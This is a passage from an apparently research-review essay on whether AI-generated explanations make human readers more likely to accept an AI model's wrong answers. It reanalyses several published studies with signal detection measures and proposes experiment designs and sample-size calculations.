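The researchers sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. Some clearly failed this test, such as a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election campaign that GPT-3 produced to support a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with deceptive explanations that failed the test than with those that passed, a difference about as large as the 0.32 points that explanations were supposed to add. So people paid some attention to the argument. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant.

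Other personal traits offered little protection. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not detectably more resistant. Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic higher were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

The 2024 version also covers 610 people who rated trivia statements instead of headlines. A wrong verdict had a larger effect on these ratings than on those for headlines, 1.19 points for false statements and 2.57 for true ones. But explanations added no significant effect, with estimates of 0.01 and −0.28. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so accept a verdict without needing reasons.

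At least one of the trivia items appears to have the wrong answer. The study counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who accepted that explanation learned something true. A single item can't account for the result, however.

A person checking news labels is in a different position from both groups because they can read the headline about the chip maker and decide for themselves whether falling shares make it a business story. GPT-3's deceptive explanations of headlines often added claims that the reader couldn't check on the spot, such as a nationwide bus tour cited in support of a false story about Planned Parenthood. A rationale that only points to words in the text adds no such claims, so its effect could well be smaller.

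### What people keep after the explanation is gone

People who check many labels may learn from the rationales as well as judge them. Someone who reads several times that chips and processors make a story Sci/Tech may start applying that rule on their own.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled: The Misinformation Effect of Explanations in Human–AI Collaboration*, tested a related idea by asking 160 people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. After a short test, participants classified 12 pictures with one of four kinds of support, then six more without any. GPT-4o's label was always correct. Its incorrect explanations attributed features visible in the picture to the wrong style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

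| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The abstract says that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, but the main test of this found no significant effect. With 40 people in each group and six pictures per person, the difference between 65.4% and 63.3% is only five answers out of 240. Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in accuracy once the support was gone. This drop was larger than in the group that had no support, by 13.1 percentage points after incorrect explanations and 12.9 points after labels alone, which is practically the same.

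The descriptions are better evidence. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower on them than those who had seen only labels, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). The explanations seem to have damaged people's grasp of why a building belongs to a style more than their ability to name the style. People may have learned the look of each style from the correctly labelled pictures but remembered the wrong reasons.

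The labels in this experiment were always correct, so it can't show whether a rationale makes a wrong answer more convincing. When both the label and the explanation are wrong, people can no longer use the labeled pictures to correct the explanation, so they might learn a bad rule more thoroughly.

### Assigned errors and a model's own errors

The researchers in all of these experiments chose the wrong answers themselves instead of using a model's own mistakes. Palta and colleagues picked wrong answers at random, Ajwani and colleagues chose the second-best ones, and Danry and colleagues reversed the truth. These are reasonable tests of what happens when someone uses a model to mislead people. The effect could be larger or smaller when a classifier mislabels a news story by mistake and then generates an explanation for its label.

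One difference is how plausible the wrong answers are. A model's own mistakes tend to occur where the text gives some support to the wrong label, as with the chip maker's headline. The model can then cite better evidence than GPT-4o could for "reload his things". But readers see the same text and may already be somewhat inclined to agree, so the rationale has less to add. In Palta and colleagues' regression, wrong answers that started at 3 had a predicted rise of only 0.11 to 0.16, and in Ajwani and colleagues' study, those that started around 3.7 rose by 0.06 to 0.10. These figures suggest that rationales add less to plausible errors, although Palta and colleagues' figures may partly reflect chance variation in the starting ratings.

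A small rise in ratings can still matter if it changes what someone does. Suppose a reader accepts any label rated above 3, the point where it seems more likely right than wrong. A rationale that moves a plausible error from 2.9 to 3.1 changes the reader's decision, while one that moves an absurd answer from 2.3 to 2.8 doesn't. We can't tell from average ratings whether decisions changed, which is one reason to run experiments in which people accept or reject the label.

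The instructions differ too. Researchers told the models to argue for one side, and Ajwani and colleagues also told them not to admit that another answer was possible. A model asked only to explain its label may hedge or mention evidence for another one. Patil's rationales for wrong predictions contained some contradicting words, though it is unclear which label they contradicted. The researchers also selected for quality. Palta and colleagues used GPT-4o because people had found its arguments more believable than those of three other models, and Danry and colleagues filtered out irrelevant or incoherent explanations. Ordinary rationales would probably be less persuasive on average.

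However, the gap is narrower than it seems under predict-then-explain, because the label is fixed before the model writes the rationale, just as it is when a researcher supplies the label. The model can write a one-sided case for Sci/Tech without being told to deceive. Readers may also examine a real classifier's rationales less carefully after seeing it get most stories right. DeepSeek-R1 labelled roughly 85% of the AG News stories correctly in Patil's removal experiment, whereas about half the feedback in the headline experiments was wrong.

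A fairly simple experiment could measure the difference. Suppose one model labels the chip maker's headline Sci/Tech by itself, and a second model correctly labels it Business. Researchers ask the first model to explain its answer and the second to explain why the label is Sci/Tech, using the same neutral wording. All readers see the same headline and wrong label, and some also see one of the two rationales. If the first model's rationales persuade more people over many such headlines, a model's own mistakes are more dangerous than studies of assigned mistakes suggest. A third set of rationales, which the second model writes with instructions to be as convincing as possible, would show how much of the effect in the existing studies came from the instructions.

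## How can the effect on readers' decisions be measured?

In an experiment where readers accept or reject each answer, let F be the share of wrong answers that they accept and H the share of right answers that they accept. Amplification is then F with the rationale minus F without it. It needs a companion for right answers:

gain on right answers = H with the rationale − H without it

Suppose rationales raise acceptance of wrong labels by 10 percentage points. If acceptance of right labels also rises by about 10 points, the rationales have mostly made readers more willing to accept any label. If it rises by 30 points, readers have become better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and a news site might tolerate the extra errors. If it doesn't rise at all, the rationales have only done harm. Rationales can also lower acceptance of wrong labels while raising acceptance of right ones, as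 they did for law school admission questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

An experiment with only wrong answers has the opposite weakness, because a reader who rejects everything gets a perfect score. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), by the developers of a commercial test of AI skills, recommends mixing errors with statements that are surprising but true, so that rejecting everything lowers the score.

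### Telling better judgement from a readiness to accept

Comparing the two differences by eye can mislead, because the same change in attitude can shift some percentages more than others. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, accounts for this better. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check an AI system for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

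The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a better impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. The reader accepts every answer whose impression is above a personal threshold. Two numbers describe this reader, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

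d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the reader's average impressions of right and wrong answers, in units of their spread. It is zero when the reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is negative when the reader leans towards accepting.

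Suppose readers accept 70% of right labels and 40% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.78. If rationales make them more lenient but no better or worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, they might accept 80% of right labels and 53% of wrong ones. Their d′ is still about 0.78 and only c has changed, from −0.14 to −0.45, even though the larger rise in acceptance for wrong labels (13 points, against 10 for right ones) looks like worse judgement.

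The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. A single pair of percentages can't confirm this, but confidence ratings can help test it. A researcher can calculate H and F counting only the confident acceptances, then counting all acceptances, and check whether d′ stays the same.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to reanalyse ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It included only cases where the person's own judgement disagreed with the advice. In those cases, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these averages give a d′ of about 0.43, meaning people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of about +0.63, meaning they were reluctant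 to take either.

Four of the datasets also included explanations, mostly highlighted words or image regions, in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in how these changed d′ or c. However, some readers of the chip maker's headline would choose Sci/Tech unaided, and a rationale might stop them from reconsidering. Berger and colleagues' analysis would not capture that effect, because it starts with readers who disagreed.

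### Exam answers with five kinds of support

Palod and colleagues ran an experiment with the right structure for measuring amplification in decisions. They recruited high school graduates and gave them problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

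The first group saw only the answer. The second saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 wrote before answering, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw a two-sided rationale, with reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be. The first two columns below are the published acceptance rates, and the other columns are calculated from them.

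| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gain on right answers | Amplification | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – | – | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | +13.6 | +3.8 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | +14.6 | −0.2 | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | +5.6 | −3.2 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
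| Two-sided rationale | 67.7% | 46.9% | +7.3 | −7.3 | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Without an explanation, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. A d′ of 0.16 means someone shown a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about 54% of the time, compared with about 65% for a d′ of 0.54.

The acceptance rates don't fit two of the abstract's claims well. The first is that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The second is that only the two-sided rationale really improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers. People accepted wrong answers no more often with the trace than without it, and they accepted many more right ones. The trace also has the highest d′ in the table, slightly above the two-sided rationale. The one-sided explanation did raise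 acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more than three times as much.

In Palod and colleagues' figures, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either the two-sided rationale or the summary, though the summary's effect was smaller. They nevertheless write that this was true only of the two-sided rationale.

A more defensible conclusion is that the two-sided rationale has an advantage over the one-sided explanation and the trace when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. The one-sided explanation and the trace both moved c further below zero, which suggests that they made readers more inclined to say yes in general, on top of any improvement in judgement. The two-sided rationale left c almost unchanged, so its whole apparent effect was on discrimination.

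However, nearly all of these differences could be due to chance. The results section gives no confidence intervals or significance tests, but the percentages imply that each group made 96 or 100 judgements of wrong answers. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the one-sided explanation's amplification would run from about −10 to +18 points, around the estimate of 3.8. For the two-sided rationale, it would run from about −21 to +7. The changes in d′ have a margin of error of about 0.5 either way, so even the trace's improvement of 0.42 isn't clearly different from zero.

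The strongest results are the gains on right answers from the trace and the one-sided explanation, whose intervals just exclude zero. Each person made several judgements, and accounting for this would widen the intervals, perhaps enough to include zero. So the experiment doesn't establish that any of the explanations made wrong answers more convincing, but it can't rule out a substantial effect either.

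The estimates are so close that the ranking depends on the measure. The trace ranks first on d′ and on F1, which combines the share of right answers that people accepted with the share of accepted answers that were right. The two-sided rationale ranks first on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to avoiding wrong answers. They tie on accuracy, at 60.4%. Choosing the main measure before collecting the data would remove the temptation to pick one afterwards.

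Asking readers whether an explanation helped can't replace any of these measures. Participants said that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the trace, even though the trace was R1's own text and the one-sided explanation wasn't. The ratings are also hard to separate from the decisions. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. Helpful traces may have persuaded them, or they may have found a trace helpful once they had decided to accept the answer.

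### Why false trust depends on the model's error rate

Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If e is the model's error rate, then:

false trust = e × F / [e × F + (1 − e) × H]

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With the one-sided explanation, readers accepted 58.0% of wrong answers and 74.0% of right ones. Half the answers were wrong, so false trust was 58.0 / (58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. Anyone who acts on accepted answers needs to know this share, but it doesn't measure amplification, and it can fall while acceptance of wrong answers rises. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%, but false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% because acceptance of right answers rose more.

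The results also contradict part of the paper's own account. Palod and colleagues write in the introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest with the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to people's inability to judge a bare answer. In the discussion, they still describe the two-sided rationale as the only kind of explanation that brought false trust below that baseline, although all four kinds did.

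Half the answers were wrong by design. Most models used for classification are wrong less often, and false trust changes a lot with the error rate. The last three columns below apply the same acceptance rates to a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | False trust, 50% wrong | False trust, 5% wrong | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 | Right answers rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
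| Nothing | 47.3% | 4.5% | 27 | 376 |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 4.0% | 29 | 247 |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 3.7% | 27 | 238 |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 3.9% | 26 | 323 |
| Two-sided rationale | 40.9% | 3.5% | 23 | 307 |

Readers behave identically in both scenarios, but false trust is more than ten times lower in the second. A company could report low false trust because its model is accurate, even if its rationales persuade people to accept nearly every error. Comparing false trust between two models, or between a laboratory test and a live system, is a poor way to judge the rationales unless the error rates match.

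The last two columns also show that rejecting right answers can be the larger problem. With the two-sided rationale, readers would accept 6 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 than with the one-sided explanation, but reject 60 more right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution* gives the standard rule for the best threshold, which amounts to rejecting an answer when:

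P(impression | wrong) / P(impression | right) > [(1 − e) / e] × (stakes for right answers / stakes for wrong answers)

The stakes for an answer, right or wrong, are the difference between the outcomes of accepting and rejecting it. If the stakes are equal and half the answers are wrong, the threshold on the right-hand side is 1, so the reader should reject whatever looks more likely to be wrong. If only 5% are wrong, the threshold is 19. Someone with a d′ of around 0.5 hardly ever gets evidence that strong and would do best to accept every answer, making 50 mistakes per 1,000 answers instead of the several hundred they would make with a threshold of 1. If accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold returns to 1.

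Making people more likely to accept a model's advice, whether right or wrong, isn't always harmful. In a study by Berger and colleagues, people who tried to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Taking more of its advice would have raised their accuracy even if they had become no better at spotting its mistakes. A moderator with a mostly reliable classifier could benefit in the same way, although a few accepted errors may matter much more than their effect on average accuracy implies.

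### Clinicians and a biased model

A frequently cited medical trial, published in JAMA in 2023, shows how easily a missing comparison can change the apparent result. In the trial, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images marking the regions the model had relied on.

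Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The AI predictions changed it by the following number of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites only the 9.1-point loss among clinicians who saw explanations with the biased predictions. The figure appears shortly after a statement that explanations can impair people's ability to detect AI errors, so a reader would naturally take it as an example. But clinicians who saw the biased predictions without explanations lost slightly more, 11.3 points, so the predictions caused the damage.

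The trial also doesn't show that the explanations helped. The difference between the two losses was 2.3 points after rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations could have made the loss anywhere from nearly 3 points worse to about 7 points better. Afroogh and colleagues are right that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but that is a weaker claim than saying the explanations did harm.

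The failure is striking because the explanations revealed the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A comparable written rationale would be "I chose Sci/Tech because it was the last label on the list", which should make any reader suspicious. But marked regions on an X-ray are harder to interpret than a sentence, so clinicians might have reacted differently to a written rationale.

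This trial measured diagnostic accuracy, which differs from acceptance of the model's answer because a clinician can reject the model's wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. To find out whether an explanation made the model's error more convincing, an experimenter should also record how often people gave the model's own answer.

### How many judgements are enough?

The number of judgements depends mostly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many judgements of wrong answers:

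n = 7.84 × [F₀(1 − F₀) + F₁(1 − F₁)] / (F₁ − F₀)²

If readers accept 54.2% of wrong answers without a rationale, detecting a 10-point rise with one takes about 375 judgements per group. Detecting the 3.8-point rise that Palod and colleagues found would take about 2,700 per group, or more than 650 people each judging four wrong answers. With their sample size, they were likely to detect only a difference of about 20 points or more.

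Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, did this kind of calculation in advance and chose a sample of 48 physicians, who each classified 40 heart recordings. That sample suited their question of whether the timing of the AI's advice changed how a failing system affected physicians' performance. It would be far too small to detect a difference of a few points in amplification between two separate groups.

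### Several judgements from each reader

The formula treats every judgement as independent, but some people accept almost everything. Four judgements from one such person carry less information than single judgements from four different people. If m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four judgements per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so 100 judgements give as much information as about 62 independent ones.

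Individual answers cause the same difficulty. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the same four problems, two of them with wrong answers, plus four that varied. Half of the judgements of wrong answers in each group were therefore about the same two problems. If one of these had an unusually persuasive explanation, it could account for much of the group's result. Adding more problems would fix this, but recruiting more people wouldn't.

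A regression can take both into account while estimating the signal detection measures:

z(probability of accepting) = a + b × rationale + s × right + t × (rationale × right) + reader + item

"Rationale" is 1 if the reader sees a rationale, and "right" is 1 if the answer is right; otherwise each is 0. The last two terms adjust for lenient readers and for answers that nearly everyone accepts. The coefficient b is the amplification on the z scale, s is d′ without a rationale, and t is the change in d′ when the rationale is added. If the last two terms are ignored, the figures for the one-sided explanation give b = 0.10 and t = 0.28.

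Calculating d′ separately for each person works badly with so few answers. Anyone who accepts all four right answers has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. Four out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This keeps d′ finite, but even someone who judges all eight answers correctly gets a d′ of only 2.56.

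Researchers need fewer participants if they show each person some answers with rationales and others without, because someone who accepts answers readily then affects both conditions equally. Each answer should appear with its rationale for half of the readers and without it for the rest. However, seeing rationales may also change how people judge answers without them, for instance by making those answers look suspicious. Researchers can avoid this by showing rationales to one group and not to another.

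### Using the model's own errors

Experimenters have good reason to simulate a model's errors instead of using real ones, because the items a real model gets wrong may differ systematically from those it gets right. Any difference in how people respond could then come from the items rather than the errors. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, in which they simulated a model that marked the letter T among similar shapes.

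This is a serious problem for d′, which compares right answers with wrong ones. It matters much less for amplification, because the same wrong answer is shown with and without its rationale, so whatever makes the item unusual affects both conditions. Natural errors are therefore suitable for measuring amplification, and they also show how persuasive a model is when it hasn't been told to deceive. For d′, researchers can match right and wrong answers on difficulty, or at least check that the change in d′ doesn't depend on a few items.

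However, the answer must be the same in both groups. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists GPT-4's diagnoses of 20 cases, including all its mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a standard output with little or no explanation. But the researchers had used different prompts for the two outputs, and GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with reasoning and 75% with the standard output. When they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in every version or wrong in every version, reasoning no longer had a significant effect.

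The other figures from that study have the same weakness. The radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when it came with step-by-step reasoning. With the standard output, they did so in 25.0% or 30.6% of cases, depending on whether the short explanation was correct. The differences between these rates don't show how much the reasoning increased reliance on wrong diagnoses, because the wrong diagnoses weren't all for the same cases.

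In Palod and colleagues' experiment, R1's errors were natural, but DeepSeek V3 wrote the one-sided explanations after being told to explain why the answer was correct. The trace was the only explanation R1 wrote itself, and its estimated amplification was practically zero. A single experiment with such wide intervals can't show that a model's own text is less persuasive than a defence written on instruction, but it is a reason to test both.

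### Keeping errors as rare as they are in practice

The recalculation for a model that is wrong 5% of the time assumed that readers would accept the same share of errors as when half the answers were wrong. This assumption is probably too optimistic. Matzen and colleagues varied their simulated model's accuracy from 50% to 95% and found that people were less likely to notice its errors when it was usually right.

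People also overlook rare targets when no AI is involved. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which the share of missed targets rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. If people overlook a model's errors in the same way, an experiment in which the model is wrong half the time will make readers look more vigilant than they would be at work.

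How rare errors are mostly affects how often readers accept the model's labels. Rare errors could also either increase or decrease a rationale's effect on acceptance of wrong labels. Readers who have learned to trust the model may accept its wrong labels even without a rationale, which leaves the rationale little to add. Or they may still check labels shown without one but skip the check when a rationale sounds reasonable.

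Testing a model at a realistic error rate requires many judgements because most of its labels are right. In Patil's word-removal experiment, DeepSeek-R1 got about 15% of AG News items wrong. At that rate, collecting 2,700 judgements of wrong labels takes 18,000 judgements in each group, and at an error rate of 5% it takes 54,000. Researchers can reduce this number by running most of the experiment with 50% errors and a smaller part with 15%, then checking whether amplification differs between the two. This comparison would detect only large differences, but those are the ones that would make the main result misleading.

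Each participant should see only one of the two error rates, or the order should vary between participants. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, so they couldn't rule out order effects. Only 6 of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that they had noticed the decline. Readers who start with a reliable model may keep trusting it when it often fails, and the experiment would then measure the effect of that earlier trust as well as the effect of the rationale.

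## When do rationales help readers catch an error?

Students who saw a language model's wrong answers to law school admission questions found the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% when they also saw the model's written explanation. This runs counter to Herrewijnen and colleagues' fear that convincing explanations make people worse at detecting errors. Other experiments support that fear, and whether explanations help seems to depend largely on what readers could check.

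### Logic questions and picture puzzles

In the law school experiment, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 80 students into four groups of 20 and gave everyone ten multiple-choice questions with answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. Their paper is titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, and another version is titled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
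|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model alone scored 60%. Students who saw its explanations scored higher than that, while those who saw only its answers scored lower.

To correct a wrong answer, a student had to reject it and then pick the right one from the remaining three, so we can't calculate the amplification from these figures. They do show that students who saw the model's explanations accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers.

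The improvement in correcting errors is based on little data. Each group gave 80 answers to the four questions that the model got wrong, so the 20-point difference amounts to 16 answers. Even if the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 35 points. The paper also gives the same test statistic for corrections as for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying error. The evidence for the gain in overall accuracy is stronger.

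The explanations were much less useful for picture puzzles, in which another 100 students had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. With the model's explanation, students agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw probabilities instead of an explanation corrected 37.5%. However, the researchers used different puzzles for different groups, and the differences in corrections weren't statistically significant.

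Cohen and colleagues suggest that the format matters because students can compare a written explanation directly with a written argument, but for a picture puzzle they have to turn the words back into shapes. The prompts also differed. For the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained only the answer it chose. For the law questions, ChatGPT-5 wrote one or two sentences about every option, including the right one, so a student who doubted its choice could read about the alternatives. Because the tasks, models and explanations all changed together, the study can't show which difference mattered.

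### Explanations that mostly win agreement

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional model, four right and four wrong. Some answers came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, some with links to three sources, and some with both.

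The d′ values here, calculated from the published percentages, show how well people told right answers from wrong ones:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first d′ is negative because the questions were deceptive, and the wrong answers looked more plausible than the right ones.

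Explanations increased agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points without sources and by 8.7 points with sources. The 4.6-point increase could be due to chance, but the average of the two, 6.7 points, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 11, so this is amplification in the strict sense. Agreement with right answers rose by similar amounts, 11.0 points without sources and 6.5 with sources. The explanations therefore made people more likely to agree whether the answer was right or wrong, and had little effect on their ability to spot errors.

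Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points without an explanation and by about 6 with one. 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people got the answer right 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had ignored the links. Part of that difference may be because people chose whether to click, and more careful participants may have clicked more often. The sources were also real and relevant, which isn't true of every link a language model provides.

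Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to make predictions from short tables of facts about a person. Half predicted whether the person earned over $108,000 a year, and half predicted whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction for each of 20 cases and learned after each case whether their own choice had been right. Three quarters also saw an explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or in what the prompt called a "propaganda and logical fallacies style".

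Explanations made people follow the predictions more often but had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, more persuasive explanations didn't produce more reliance. Only neutral explanations increased reliance significantly (p = 0.03). The effect of persuasive explanations fell just short of significance (p = 0.09), and the effect of propaganda was weaker. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong.

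These participants had the same facts as the model, but the facts weren't enough to determine the right answer. For example, nobody can be sure whether a student passed from their absences and study time alone. In another case, GPT-4o predicts a high income for an executive who works only 28 hours a week. The short hours are evidence against this, but the neutral explanation suggests that bonuses and stock options could make up for them. A reader may find this unconvincing but can't prove it wrong.

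### Can the reader verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the answer. Suppose a computer says there is a way through a maze. Finding the route could take a long time, but if the explanation highlights it, anyone can quickly check that it doesn't cross a wall. Such a check works only for some answers. If the computer says there is no way through, showing one blocked route doesn't prove it right.

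Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In only five did explanations help people and AI together outperform either one alone, and in all five the explanation made the answer verifiable. This supports the theory, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations made verification possible, and they probably knew the results. Outperforming both the person and the AI is also harder than catching a few more errors.

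The theory fits the later experiments fairly well. A law school question contains all the information needed to answer it, so students could check the model's reasoning against the text. Kim and colleagues' participants could verify an answer only by opening a source, and Marusich and colleagues' participants couldn't verify one at all.

### Putting the evidence beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easy. They asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as "All tea bags contain harmful microplastics". Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes per claim, with two documents containing the evidence available in the same window. They could either use the system's verdict or say that it needed more research.

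All three groups saw the system's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. One group saw nothing more, another also saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third also saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, for example because the documents conflicted.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
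| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The version of the paper in Sun's doctoral thesis includes a separate test of the wrong verdicts, which found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.307). But the estimated amplification for explanations of the verdict is 4.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +12 if the judgements are treated as independent. That estimate is close to the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found without sources, even though the two studies reached conflicting conclusions.

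Participants in this experiment used wrong verdicts far less often than participants in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with wrong answers, but rejecting a wrong verdict was also easier. They could ask for more research without knowing the right answer, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to choose between two answers to a hard question.

There is better evidence that people used the documents. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". But the explanations replaced some of this reading. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

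Every group could see the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show what the explanations would have done without it. An older study does include that comparison. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people, 16 in each of five groups, judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive. ChatGPT's explanations, which included a verdict, were right for 78% of the claims. The columns below show how often people judged the claims correctly:

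| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

People who saw no explanation also saw no verdict, so the drop in accuracy from 49% to 35% doesn't measure how much the explanations themselves made ChatGPT's wrong verdicts more convincing. Adding the passages raised accuracy on ChatGPT's errors from 35% to 43%, but the improvement wasn't significant. People did better on these claims with the passages alone.

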